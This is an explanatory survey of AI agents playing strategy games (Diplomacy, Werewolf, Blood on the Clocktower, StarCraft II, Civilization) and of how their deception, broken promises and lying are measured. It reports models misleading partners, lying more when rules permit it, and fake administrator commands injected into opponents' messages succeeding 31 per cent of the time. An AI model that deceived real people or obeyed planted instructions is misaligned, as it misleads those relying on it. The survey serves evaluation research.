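Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, with five minutes of negotiation per turn. It scored 25.8 per cent on average, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4 per cent. The seven scores in a game add up to 100 per cent, so a high score for Cicero lowers its opponents' average. An equal share of 14.3 per cent is therefore the fairer baseline, and Cicero scored 1.8 times that. It ranked in the top 10 per cent of players who played more than one game, and second of the 19 who played at least five.

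Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talks to. Press coverage instead emphasized deception, as in Popular Science's *Meta’s new AI can use deceit to conquer a board game world*. The disagreement is partly about what counts as deception.

Cicero bases each message on the orders it currently intends to play, so it does not plan one move and deliberately announce another for the same turn. It can still mislead in several ways:

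- It may change its plan after sending a message. When it chooses its own orders, λ is only 0.003. Even if the imitation model rates the promised order 100 times as likely as an attack, Cicero attacks when that raises its expected value by more than 0.014.
- A promise about later turns does not describe Cicero's own plan, because the imitation model supplies the intended orders for those turns.
- The filter for harmful messages conceals attacks from their victims.
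- Some messages that contradict the plan get past the filters.

Bakhtin and colleagues also waited until the research had ended to tell the players that one of them was a program. Cicero is therefore honest only about its current plan for the current turn. A partner who relied on its messages beyond that turn could still be misled.

### A harness for any model

Cicero needed specialised training and data from human games. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built a harness that lets ordinary LLMs play the full game, including the negotiation. For each territory, the prompt lists the owner, the units present, the neighbouring provinces, the nearest foreign units and the nearest supply centres left to capture, with the path to each. It also contains legal orders, recent orders, the model's goals, its relationships on a five-step scale from enemy to ally, and a private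 diary. If a model returns an invalid order, the harness prompts it again, and if that fails, orders the unit to hold.

The harness scores each game as

$$\text{score} = Y_{\text{alive}} + SC + W\,(Y_{\text{max}} - Y_{\text{win}})$$

*Y*<sub>alive</sub> is the year of elimination or, for a survivor, the final year. *SC* is the number of supply centres at that point, and *W* is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. The published scores imply that years count from 1900. France starts with three centres, so if it survives until 1925 without gaining any, it scores 25 + 3 = 28. If it wins in 1915 with 18 centres, it scores 25 + 18 + 10 = 53. Most of a typical score therefore comes from survival.

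Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters.

| Model (tested in 2025) | Score |
|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 ± 3.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 40.6 ± 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5 ± 2.7 |
| o4-mini | 39.1 ± 2.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.0 ± 2.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.1 ± 2.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 35.4 ± 2.1 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 32.3 ± 1.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 31.1 ± 1.1 |
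| Gemma 3 12B | 29.4 ± 1.0 |

The test separates strong models from weak ones but cannot rank the top six. All of these models are more than a year old, so the best models of late 2026 may do much better. Testing a model cost between $15 and $250.

As in poker, the prompt strongly affects play. A mildly aggressive prompt reduced the share of Mistral Small's orders that were holds from 58.9 to 45.8 per cent, and a prompt describing holds as a sure way to lose cut it to 24.1 per cent. With the latter prompt, Devstral-Small won nine of ten games as France, up from three, a difference that chance alone would produce about one time in fifty. Repeating the list of legal moves, adding twelve examples and leaving out old orders also made orders succeed more often. Duffy and colleagues compare prompts by replaying a single turn 30 to 120 times, which uses about an eightieth of the tokens that the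 same number of full games would.

Messages from other players are also a security risk. In one Diplomacy experiment, Turkey had to win over six hostile powers, all played by Mistral Small. Lies improved a relationship in 11 per cent of attempts, while fake administrator commands inside messages succeeded in 31 per cent. Developers should therefore test whether an agent obeys instructions in an opponent's messages.

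### Results with and without negotiation

Adding talks can make a strong model do worse. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SPIN-Bench*, ran Diplomacy both ways in a setting with four LLM agents:

| Model | Supply centres, no talks | Supply centres, with talks | Successful attacks, no talks | Successful attacks, with talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 17 | 10 | 44% | 83% |
| o1-preview | 15 | 11 | 69% | 67% |
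| DeepSeek-R1 | 16 | 16 | 47% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 17 | 33% | 37% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 7 | 8 | 14% | 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 5 | 23% | 20% |

Yao and colleagues suggest that social interaction disrupts the reasoning of strong planners such as o1. But a larger share of o1's attacks succeeded when it could talk, which disrupted reasoning would not easily explain. Its messages were also the most peaceful of the six models', and other players accepted 67 per cent of its proposals, the highest rate. A simpler explanation is that o1 made peace with players whose territory it would otherwise have taken. The centre counts are whole numbers, so they may come from single games, and chance could explain much of the difference.

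Duffy and colleagues found a similar pattern with o3. It outscored Kimi K2 by 3.1 points without negotiation, a statistically significant gap, but by only 0.65 points with negotiation, which could easily be due to chance. They suggest that o3's good relationships made it reluctant to attack its allies. A developer can check for this by running the same agent with and without negotiation. If it does worse with negotiation, the remedy may be a clearer rule for when to end an alliance rather than better tactics.

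### How people and models negotiate

Another approach is to compare models' messages with those of successful human players. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) used a small model, Qwen3-8B, to sort messages from about 4,000 human games into eight tactics, including discussing moves, giving reasons, sharing information about third parties, building rapport, apologising and reassuring. The model's labels agreed with experts' labels better than crowd workers' labels did.

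All eight tactics correlated with gains in supply centres over the year. Discussing moves had the strongest correlation, at 0.24, followed by rapport at 0.20. These correlations are weak, and even the strongest accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in gains. A program that used the tactics to predict whether a player would gain centres was right about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It is also unclear whether the tactics caused the gains, since a player who is about to capture a province has more moves to discuss and more reason to be friendly to whoever is helping.

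Li and colleagues had three models of 8 to 24 billion parameters write replies in 1,000 situations from human Diplomacy games. The largest, Magistral, came closest to the human mix of tactics, and a distilled reasoning model was furthest away. All three had trouble matching how people share personal thoughts and reassure a partner. Fine-tuning on 18,420 human messages from turns where the player gained supply centres brought the models closer to human style. Li and colleagues did not test whether the fine-tuned models won more games, so there is no evidence yet that sounding more human improves results.

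### Richelieu and DipLLM

*Richelieu* (Guan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) improves on a plain LLM at Diplomacy by adding a memory, without changing the model's weights. On each turn, the agent infers the other players' relationships and aims, sets a short-term goal, and revises that goal using similar past situations. It then negotiates and chooses orders. It judges whether another player is lying by comparing the player's message with their inferred aim, similar past cases and a running score of their honesty. The agent fills its memory through self-play, so it needs no data from human games.

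Guan and colleagues added the parts one at a time to GPT-4 and played three copies of the agent against four of Cicero, with talks allowed:

| Agent | Wins per seat | Eliminated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0.4% | 94.6% |
| + model of the other players | 0.7% | 87.5% |
| + short-term goals | 3.3% | 65.3% |
| + negotiation steps | 3.8% | 57.3% |
| + reflection on memory | 5.2% | 48.7% |
| + self-play | 6.7% | 44.4% |

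Short-term goals added the most wins. The negotiation steps added few wins but helped the agent survive. This fits an analysis by Wongkamjan and colleagues, cited by Duffy and colleagues, which attributes Cicero's success mainly to strategy and less to communication.

The full Richelieu agent won about 0.7 percentage points more often per seat than Cicero, averaged over games with three copies of Richelieu and games with four. If each arrangement had 1,000 games, the usual number in the study, this difference is about 1.5 standard errors. Richelieu roughly matched Cicero, a notable result for an agent that learned from no human games.

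DipLLM, the agent of Xu and colleagues, changes the weights of Llama 3 8B and plays only the form without messages. It splits a turn into one decision per unit. A unit has about 26 possible orders, so three units have 26<sup>3</sup> = 17,576 combinations, but three separate decisions involve only 78 options. To keep the units coordinated, each decision takes the earlier ones into account:

$$\pi(a^1, \dots, a^D \mid s) = \prod_{d=1}^{D} \pi(a^d \mid s, a^1, \dots, a^{d-1})$$

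Here *s* is the board and *a<sup>d</sup>* is the order for unit *d*. In one of the paper's prompts, Turkey has already ordered an army in Bulgaria and a fleet in the Aegean Sea to support an attack on Greece. The model then chooses the order for the fleet in the Ionian Sea, the unit that has to attack.

The training data came from games played by DipNet, an older program that had learned from human games. A version of piKL search estimated the value of the orders, and the training gave more weight to orders with higher values. Against six copies of DipNet, the split and the fine-tuning worked far better together than separately:

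| Version of the agent | Share of the score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2% |
| Fine-tuning only | 0.8% |
| One decision per unit only | 9.9% |
| Both | 29.4% |

A player's score is the square of its number of supply centres divided by the sum of the squares for all seven players, so equal players average 14.3 per cent. Direct preference optimization, which also did badly in Kuhn poker, scored only 1.2 per cent.

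In Diplomacy games against a mixed group of programs, DipLLM scored 23.0 per cent and Cicero 20.8 per cent, each with a standard error of 0.3 or less. Cicero played without its search, and neither agent could exchange messages. Xu and colleagues also report that DipLLM stayed ahead when Cicero used its search. DipLLM therefore chose better moves than Cicero in that setting, but the result does not measure negotiating ability.

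Xu and colleagues state that DipLLM used 1.5 per cent of Cicero's training data. They estimated Cicero's total from its GPU use because the original paper gives no exact figure. The comparison also leaves out the human games used to train DipNet. To apply the method to a new game, a developer would first need a program like DipNet and a search to label its moves.

### One promise, from message to order

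Players in Diplomacy can judge a promise by comparing what happens if it is kept with what happens if it is broken. In an exchange that Bakhtin and colleagues use to illustrate Cicero's training, England offers France the help of its fleet in the North Sea. France replies that its army in Belgium is moving to Holland, and England agrees to support the move. If a single German army holds Holland, England's support lets France attack with strength 2 against 1 and take the province. Without that support, the attack fails.

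When the orders appear, England's fleet has tried to move into Holland itself. The attacks block each other and all three units stay where they were. England broke its promise, but an evaluator can't tell from the messages and orders alone whether it lied. England may have planned this from the start, or Germany may have offered it a better deal a minute after it agreed to help France. To tell these apart, the evaluator needs to know what England planned when it sent the promise.

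| Plan when England sent the promise | Final order | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Support France | Supports France | Kept, even if an attack on the fleet cancels the support |
| Support France | Moves to Holland | Change of plan |
| Move to Holland | Moves to Holland | Lie |
| Move to Holland | Supports France | False when sent, but kept in the end |
| Support France | Misstated support order, so the fleet holds | Mistake |

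After a change of plan, the evaluator can also check whether England still had time to warn France and chose not to.

Cicero's plans are easy to inspect because the program stores its intended orders with each message. The harness can prompt an ordinary LLM for a private plan before the talks begin. *When Agents Lie* (2026) uses a similar private planning stage in repeated games to separate premeditated lies from other broken promises. But a model's stated plan may not match what it would do, just as the models in earlier experiments made moves that contradicted their stated beliefs.

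A stronger test uses Cicero's definition of intent, which is what the players would do if the conversation stopped there. The evaluator makes 30 copies of the game at the moment the model promises to support France, ends the talks in each copy and has the model write its orders. If the model supports France in 28 copies but attacks in the real game, it probably changed its plan after making the promise. If it supports France in only two, the promise was false when the model sent it. A result near 15 suggests that the model had not decided whether to support France when it made the promise.

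### Measured rates of broken promises

Duffy and colleagues used GPT-4o to find promises in France's messages and a second copy of the model to judge whether France's next orders kept them. They tracked four models over eight games each. For Qwen3 and Mistral Small, the last column averages the rates for each type of promise, weighted by how often the model made that type.

| Model | Defence | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support | All promises |
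|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% | about 44% |
| Mistral Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% | about 46% |
| Kimi K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% | 51.2% |

Among these four models, Kimi K2 broke the most promises and Gemini 2.5 Flash the fewest, yet their game scores were too close to tell apart. This result does not support the subtitle of Every's article, "The models that did the best learned to lie, deceive, and betray".

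All four models broke promises of support and joint attack far more often than promises of neutrality. Duffy and colleagues see this as a sign that models understand which promises require a sacrifice to keep. Passive or clumsy play could produce the same pattern, because a unit that does nothing keeps a promise of neutrality but breaks a promise of support. Many models, especially small ones, ordered their units to hold more than half the time, and the game engine rejected 6 to 14 per cent of orders. The standard prompt's list of possible orders also omits support for other players' units, so a model that promises such support has to work out the order itself.

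The judge's instructions define promises broadly, including phrases such as "Let's..." and "We should...", as well as conditional offers, which bind nobody if the other player does not meet the condition. To check reliability, Duffy and colleagues compared GPT-4o with itself at three temperature settings on 50 messages. Its verdicts agreed 84 per cent of the time, but this does not show that a person would agree with them. The rates are best read as how often orders failed to match earlier messages. They are an upper limit on lying only if the judge missed few broken promises.

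In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents in a game about shared resources declared what they would do next turn. The declarations were false 44 per cent of the time when the rules did not permit lying and 65 per cent when they did. The study counts every mismatch as a lie, even an announced attack that never came, though the agent might have changed its mind. The separate categories are therefore more useful than the total. When lying was permitted, the share of declarations in which an agent named one target and attacked another doubled from 17 to 34 per cent. Passive play cannot explain that increase, because this category only includes cases where the agent attacked someone.

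Newer models also negotiate in *Age of LLM* (2026), a two-player war game that tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5, over 54 matches. The models made many diplomatic offers but almost never trusted each other's, and accepted peace only once. Distrust is reasonable in a game with only one opponent, where a player who helps the other side usually hurts itself. In Diplomacy, two allies can both gain while a third player loses, so a model that refused every offer would miss much of the benefit of negotiating.

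## Werewolf and other hidden-role games

Most players in Werewolf do not know who is on their own side, whereas in Diplomacy everyone knows which country each player controls. *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) uses a seven-player version with two werewolves, a Seer, a Doctor and three ordinary villagers. The werewolves know each other, while the five players on the village side know only their own roles. Each night the werewolves choose a player to kill, the Seer learns whether one player is a werewolf, and the Doctor protects one player. Each day the survivors speak in turn and then vote one player out. The village side wins when both werewolves are gone, and the werewolves win when they make up half of the survivors. Avalon, the game of quests and traitors that *Strategist* plays, is also a hidden-role game.

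A bluff in poker puts chips at risk, but anyone in Werewolf can claim to be the Seer without immediate risk. Most other moves are also speech. The werewolves are outnumbered and would lose quickly if everyone knew their roles, so they have to mislead the others. The other players' ignorance helps them a great deal. In a six-player game with two werewolves, if each vote removes a random player and the Doctor never saves anyone, the village side wins only one game in twelve. The first vote hits a werewolf with probability 1/3, and if it misses, the werewolves win that night. If it hits, the remaining werewolf kills one player overnight, and the next vote has to find that werewolf among four players, which happens with probability 1/4.

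### Updating a belief about the werewolf

Suppose that one werewolf is gone and four players remain: Anna, Ben, Carl and a villager who is trying to work out which of those three is the last werewolf. Anna accuses Ben, and Carl then votes for Ben. By Bayes' rule, the villager multiplies the probability of each suspect by the chance of what just happened if that suspect is the werewolf, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The chances in this table are assumptions:

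| Werewolf | Belief at first | Chance that Anna accuses Ben | Belief after the accusation | Chance that Carl votes for Ben | Belief after the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 33% | 0.4 | 36% | 0.5 | 29% |
| Ben | 33% | 0.5 | 45% | 0.6 | 44% |
| Carl | 33% | 0.2 | 18% | 0.9 | 26% |

The vote against Ben barely changes how likely he is to be a werewolf, but it makes Carl more suspect, because a werewolf would gladly join a vote that removes a villager. A listener who took both players at their word, and treated each attack on Ben as twice as likely if he is a werewolf, would put the chance that he is one at 67 per cent.

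Choosing the likelihoods is the hard part. In Kuhn poker they follow from the equilibrium, but nobody knows an equilibrium for free conversation, and a werewolf who knows how listeners weigh evidence can use that to mislead them. With two werewolves among six other players, the belief must also assign a probability to each of 15 possible pairs, which the separate probabilities for each player in *Strategist* cannot represent.

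### Learning to choose among statements

An early Avalon program, DeepRole, combined CFR with deduction about players' roles but played without conversation. LLMs could converse, but their choices were predictable. Xu, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4 play rock-paper-scissors 100 times. Each time it reasoned that it should choose at random, but it still favoured rock. In Werewolf, an LLM agent tended to kill Player 0 on the first night, so a Doctor who noticed could always protect that player.

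Their agent therefore separates writing a statement from choosing it:

1. An LLM sorts what it has heard into facts, likely truths and likely lies. It then guesses each player's role and rates each player's reliability from 1 to 10.
2. The LLM writes several candidate statements, one at a time, with an instruction to make each strategically different from the earlier ones.
3. A small neural network reads the situation and the candidates, gives each candidate a probability, and draws one.

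Reinforcement learning trains only the network, which plays against its own past versions and against LLM agents with fixed styles of play. Having several candidates helped only when the network chose among them. The agent then won 30 per cent of games on the village side and 70 per cent as the werewolves. When the LLM chose instead, the agent won 23 and 61 per cent, almost the same as with a single candidate (22 and 61 per cent).

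Xu, Yu and colleagues also recruited 160 people. One player, either a person or an agent, joined six people or six copies of the trained agent:

| Player in the seventh seat | With six people: village side / werewolf | With six trained agents: village side / werewolf |
|---|---|---|
| LLM agent without the network | 29% / 54% | 25% / 61% |
| Trained agent | 36% / 67% | 30% / 70% |
| Person | 38% / 66% | 28% / 67% |

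The trained agent did about as well as an average person, but each figure comes from about 100 games, so the difference between any two figures is uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way. The human players also knew which players were programs.

### Latent Space Policy Optimization

The network can only choose from what the LLM writes. *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game* (Xu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) trains the LLM as well, using Latent Space Policy Optimization (LSPO). Llama 3 8B plays against itself and writes varied statements for each role. An embedding model turns each statement into a list of numbers, and a clustering algorithm groups similar statements. Each group, such as "pretend to be the Seer", counts as a single move, which makes the game small enough for DeepCFR, the neural-network version of CFR. Finally, direct preference optimization (DPO)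 trains the LLM to prefer statements from the groups that CFR favours, and the cycle repeats with the new model.

In the first round, one group consisted of werewolves who gave away their own role by accident. By the third, that group had disappeared, and the werewolves were inventing Seer results and defending each other. Against the final agent, the win rate of each round's agent rose from 54 to 73 per cent as the werewolves and from 18 to 27 per cent on the village side. The other agents faced the same opponent:

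| Agent | Village side | Werewolves |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct (prompt only) | 16% | 58% |
| ReCon (prompt only) | 16% | 60% |
| Cicero-like, with 13 fixed moves | 21% | 66% |
| The 2023 agent with a trained network | 25% | 69% |
| LSPO | 27% | 73% |

At 100 games per figure, LSPO is ahead of the prompt-only agents, but its lead over the 2023 agent could easily be due to chance. CFR's two-player guarantee does not apply here either.

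A developer who copies the method should make DPO prefer statements with higher regret, although Xu, Gu and colleagues write that it should prefer those with lower regret. Under their own formula, as in ordinary CFR, higher regret means that a move would have earned more.

### Training on wins and losses alone

*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses neither the network nor the solver. Qwen3-4B first imitated turns from games that stronger models had won. It then played Werewolf and two other hidden-role games and learned from the final results. It held one seat, frozen copies of it filled the rest of its team, and Gemma 3 27B played the other side. The program played each deal eight times and compared the results, so that winning an easy deal did not count as skill.

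Against Gemma, the model's win rate on the three games rose from 33 per cent to 57 per cent after imitation and 81 per cent after reinforcement learning. On three games outside the training set, including The Chameleon, it rose from 39 to 54 per cent. This transfer was fragile, since in a second run with the same settings the win rate on those games reached 51 per cent early on and then fell to 38 per cent.

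Training whole teams worked equally well on the practice games, but gains on unfamiliar games levelled off sooner. This may be because copies of the model developed conventions that only they shared, as in self-play Diplomacy.

### Agents that receive an explicit belief

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and have code track the suspects. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, did this for a nine-player Werewolf game. After each claim, vote or death, their code updates the probability *b* that a player has a given role:

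$$\text{logit}(b_{\text{new}}) = \text{logit}(b_{\text{old}}) + w\,d\,c$$

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, *w* is the weight of that kind of event, *d* is its direction, and *c* is the speaker's credibility. A product of 0.6 multiplies the odds by 1.8, which raises a suspicion of 33 per cent to 48 per cent. Gao and colleagues set the weights by hand, so the result only approximates Bayes' rule.

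In 200 pairs of games played with deepseek-chat, both games in a pair used the same random seeds, but only one included the belief in the prompt. The village side won 39.0 per cent of games with the belief and 20.5 per cent without it. Yet the agents' actions matched the belief's top target only about 21 per cent of the time.

Gao and colleagues call this a lower bound on how much the agents used the belief, because it counts only exact matches. An agent might use the belief to narrow its suspects to two and vote for the second, or to speak more cautiously, and neither would count as a match. The figure also averages over both sides. The match rate was 37 per cent when only the village side received beliefs and 9 per cent when only the werewolves did, probably because a werewolf's top suspect is usually its own partner. But some matches may be coincidence, since an agent choosing at random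 among five living players would match 20 per cent of the time. The figure is therefore a lower bound only if the belief caused the matches.

Kingston and colleagues warn against comparing the 21 per cent with their own scores for how well moves fit beliefs, because a belief can have several best replies but only one player as its top target.

The cause of the higher win rate is unclear. Giving the belief only to the werewolves raised the village side's win rate to 31 per cent, more than giving it only to the village side did (25 per cent). Better deduction by the villagers cannot explain that. One visible change was that the Witch, who can poison one player, poisoned the wrong person in 4 of 200 games instead of 22.

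Telling agents more forcefully to follow the top suspect did not help. The match rate rose only from 25 to 28 per cent, and the village side's win rate fell from 41 to 36 per cent, which could be chance with 80 games in each condition. Gao and colleagues suggest that the belief often spread suspicion too evenly to be worth following. A harness could therefore show how far the top suspect leads the next one, and press the model to follow the belief only when the gap is large.

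### Game Arena's Werewolf leaderboard

Google DeepMind and Kaggle added Werewolf to Game Arena in February 2026. It was the platform's first team game and the first played entirely in natural language, with models playing on both sides. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places on the leaderboard of 22 January. Kelly credits them with spotting contradictions between players' claims and votes, and using those contradictions to persuade team-mates.

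According to Kelly, the game tests how well a model communicates, negotiates and handles ambiguity, which are skills AI assistants need when they work with people or other agents. Without causing real-world harm, researchers can also use it to study how well a model detects manipulation and how well it deceives.

The leaderboard ranks models by an "Equilibrium Rating" and lists the average cost of a game. The announcement does not define the rating. Such ratings generally weight opponents by a game-theoretic equilibrium instead of averaging over whoever took part, so adding several weak models should not raise the ratings of models that beat them. A single rating still does not separate skill at lying from skill at catching liars.

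Game Arena's newer combined ranking, described in *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026), covers ten games but not Werewolf. Blood on the Clocktower, a more complex relative of Werewolf, provides better evidence about the models of late 2026. *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) reports 386 games in which one model controlled all the good players and another controlled all the evil ones. GPT-6 Astra came first, about 430 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.6, a lead that corresponds to winning 92 per cent of their games.

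In one game, Astra's evil leader claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that learns who may be evil, and accused its own accomplice, who had volunteered to be accused. The good team executed the accomplice, and another player's power confirmed the accusation. The leader became the most trusted player, and the evil team won. A belief formula that raises a speaker's credibility after each correct accusation would also have rated the leader as more credible.

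### Scoring deception apart from detection

A model's role can affect its win rate more than its skill does. Playing against copies of itself, the 2023 agent won 30 per cent of games on the village side and 70 per cent as the werewolves. It would win 41 per cent overall if roles were assigned at random, which would make it a werewolf in two games out of seven, but 50 per cent if it played each side equally often. Models should therefore be compared on the same mix of roles, and preferably on the same role assignments in each game.

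Team-mates add noise to an agent's score, because a villager who identifies the werewolf still needs others to vote the same way. Filling a whole team with one model removes this problem, but then the score also depends on how well the model coordinates with copies of itself. To predict how an agent will do among people or other models, an evaluator should place it in a single seat, vary its team-mates and expect to need many more games. Each team game also yields only one result. Plomecka and colleagues found that their scheduler had counted each team game as four, which overstated the scheduler's savings.

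The strongest argument for separate scores comes from He and colleagues, who split their results by side. The table pools all six games:

| Skill and opponent | Untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the hidden player, against Gemma | 26% | 44% | 61% |
| Finding the hidden player, against Qwen3.8-27B | 31% | 41% | 57% |
| Staying hidden, against Gemma | 46% | 52% | 74% |
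| Staying hidden, against Qwen3.8-27B | 27% | 38% | 38% |

Reinforcement learning improved the model's detection against both opponents but improved its hiding only against Gemma, its training partner, so the hiding it learned seems specific to Gemma.

Two models with the same overall rating can have different strengths. On the Clocktower Radio leaderboard in May 2026, Kimi K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro had almost equal ratings, 1747 and 1743. Kimi won 76 per cent of its games as good and 74 per cent as evil, while MiMo won 88 and 58 per cent. Kimi had played 34 matches and MiMo 26, so luck could account for these differences.

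Win rates by side measure deception and detection only indirectly, since werewolves also win through well-chosen kills and villagers through persuasion. To measure detection, an evaluator can record how often votes go to a werewolf, or ask each player whom they suspect before the vote. To measure deception, the harness can check players' claims against the true roles. *WOLF*, by Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, measured the two separately. Werewolves deceived in 31 per cent of their turns, and 71 to 73 per cent of the statements that other players flagged as deceptive were in fact deceptive. The second figure leaves out lies that nobody flagged, so an evaluator should also report the share of lies that players caught.

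Models may score well at detection without reasoning much about motives. *Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) argues that in a two-sided game all suspicious behaviour points to the same side, so a model can do well by recognising suspicious language. Mittal added a Jester, who wins by being voted out. Over 60 games with GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, the Jester won 60 to 70 per cent of games and the werewolves never won more than 20 per cent. GPT-4.1's werewolves knew that the Jester was not one of them, but in 60 to 70 per cent of games they still helped vote the Jester out on the first day, which gave the Jester the win. The exact rates are uncertain because the games covered three models in two settings each, with about ten games per combination.

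## Long strategy games and Pokémon battles

Civilization is a series of computer games in which each player explores a mostly hidden map, founds cities, researches technologies, and trades and fights with rivals. A game can last more than 300 turns, and players can win in several ways, such as by conquest or through a space programme. In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's bases. The game runs in real time, so play continues while a player decides what to do.

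### Why the model cannot control every unit

*Vox Deorum* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a player in the middle of a Civilization V game directs about ten cities and fifty units. A text description of a single late turn can reach 100,000 tokens, which leaves little room for a record of earlier turns. Much of that text is irrelevant to the decision at hand. *SAGA* (2026) reports the same problem with agents for Freeciv, an open-source game modelled on Civilization, whose late-game prompts exceed 15,000 tokens per step.

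In StarCraft II, the larger problem is speed. *JEV-Star* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-6 Astra to write plans for the game. A typical plan took 28 seconds and cost about $0.23. The system's winning games lasted 14 minutes on average, so a model that spent 28 seconds on every action could act only 30 times. The system made about 720 decisions per game, which would cost about $165 at $0.23 each.

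Long games also give little feedback before the end. The current score can mislead, because investments pay off late and rivals can undo a lead. *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (2026) reports that the score is misleading in 8 to 68 per cent of position pairs, depending on the game.

### One decision cycle

Most agents for these games therefore use the language model to set goals and a faster controller, usually ordinary code, to turn them into orders for each unit. This division of work is older than LLMs. *Terra Nova* (2025) describes a 2010 program that learned to play Civilization IV by choosing among four styles of play, which a scripted controller carried out.

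JEV-Star has three layers. GPT-6 Astra updates the plan about once a minute. JEV, a fast model that picks from a list of options, chooses an action up to once a second. Code draws up the list and carries out the choice. The log of one win shows how the agent built its second base:

1. At 1:34, GPT-6 Astra made a second base the priority once the agent had about 19 workers.
2. A base costs 400 minerals. While the agent saved up, code could remove less important purchases from JEV's list.
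3. At 2:56, the agent had 400 minerals and the base appeared on the list. JEV chose it in 0.39 seconds.
4. Code picked the site and sent the order.
5. Eight seconds later, the game state showed the new base under construction.

The old plan stays in effect until a new one arrives, so a slow reply from GPT-6 Astra does not stop play. The plan also sets one army strength for starting an attack and another for ending it. With a single threshold, small losses and reinforcements could make the army repeatedly start and stop attacking.

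### StarCraft II

This line of work began with *Large Language Models Play StarCraft II* (2023), which introduced TextStarCraft II, a text interface that gives the model high-level choices instead of control over each unit. Its method, chain of summarization, condenses the observations so the model can decide faster. The game's built-in AI has ten levels, the top three of which cheat, according to *Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy* (2025). Ma, Mi and colleagues, who built TextStarCraft II, tested ten models, and most beat the built-in AI at level 5. GPT-4 Turbo won 12 of 20 games at that level, and in a separate test GPT-3.5 won about 8 per cent at level 6.

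One successor, *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026), adds a memory of earlier games. *Orak* (2025) pauses the game while the model thinks, so its results do not show whether an agent can keep up in real time.

JEV-Star won all four of its games against the built-in AI at levels 5 to 7, including two at level 7, the highest level at which that AI doesn't cheat. It lost its only game at level 8, where the AI has an unfair view of the map. The four wins cost an average of $3.71 each, 96 per cent of it for GPT-6 Astra. JEV-Star's win rate at level 7 is uncertain, because an agent that wins only half its games there would still win two out of two a quarter of the time.

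Ma, Zhao and colleagues also ran an earlier version with JEV alone for one game at level 2, and it did not win within the 20-minute limit. It kept buying whatever it could afford and never had more than 335 minerals, so a second base never appeared on its list. Five times, it ordered an attack and then a retreat within two seconds.

JEV therefore seems to need a plan, but not necessarily one written by an LLM. In all four wins, the agent ordered its second base between 2:39 and 2:57 and followed nearly the same opening. A fixed build order with the same saving rule might have done as well in this phase. The comparison with JEV alone is not enough to tell, because the two versions also differed in how they described and carried out the options.

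Plans helped less in small battles, where JEV chose every unit's moves. Over 105 battles, the full system raised the share of enemy units destroyed from 16.5 to 37.7 per cent, but wins rose only from 3 to 7. Units often failed to back away while their weapons reloaded. They kept attacking in 794 of the 930 decisions where an enemy was close and retreat was possible.

### Civilization with the model removed

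*CivRealm* (2024) introduced an environment for language models and reinforcement-learning agents in Freeciv, a turn-based game that gives a model time to plan. According to a summary by Chen, Cheng and colleagues, both kinds of agent managed the mini-games but struggled to survive full games. The language models had trouble with defence, economic balance and crises. The reinforcement-learning agents built too many units, which raised their score in the short term but held back their growth.

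Vox Deorum gives the model a narrower job. It replaces only the part of the built-in AI that sets strategy in Vox Populi, a popular modification of Civilization V. Each turn, the model reads a report and chooses what kind of victory to pursue, what to research, which policies to adopt and how aggressive to be. The game's own code still moves the units and runs the cities.

In games with four players, the model set the strategy for one and the built-in AI controlled the other three. GPT-OSS-120B played 983 games and GLM-4.6 played 425. In another 919 games, the built-in AI took the model's place. After adjustment for the strength of each civilization, GPT-OSS-120B won 2.7 percentage points less often than the built-in AI, and GLM-4.6 won 1.6 points less often. The reported significance levels imply 95% intervals of roughly −6.5 to +1.2 points for GPT-OSS-120B and −6.7 to +3.5 points for GLM-4.6,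 so any advantage from these models is small. A game with GPT-OSS-120B cost less than a dollar.

A tie could mean that the models' strategy is as good as the expert rules, or that strategy barely matters because the code that moves the units almost entirely determines the result. *CivBench* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a "null" player, which keeps the unit-control code but fixes the strategic settings and picks technologies and policies at random. The null player played 50 games against the built-in AI, while seven LLMs played 307 other games with eight players each.

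The ratings below use the Elo scale, with the built-in AI set at 1500. They are based on each player's estimated chance of winning throughout the game, because the in-game score predicts little except conquest. Some models read the full report, while others received briefings written by GPT-OSS-120B. The costs are calculated from the study's totals at March 2026 prices, without discounts.

| Who sets the strategy | Rating | Model cost per game |
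|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, briefings | 1503 | $6.90 |
| Built-in rules | 1500 | None |
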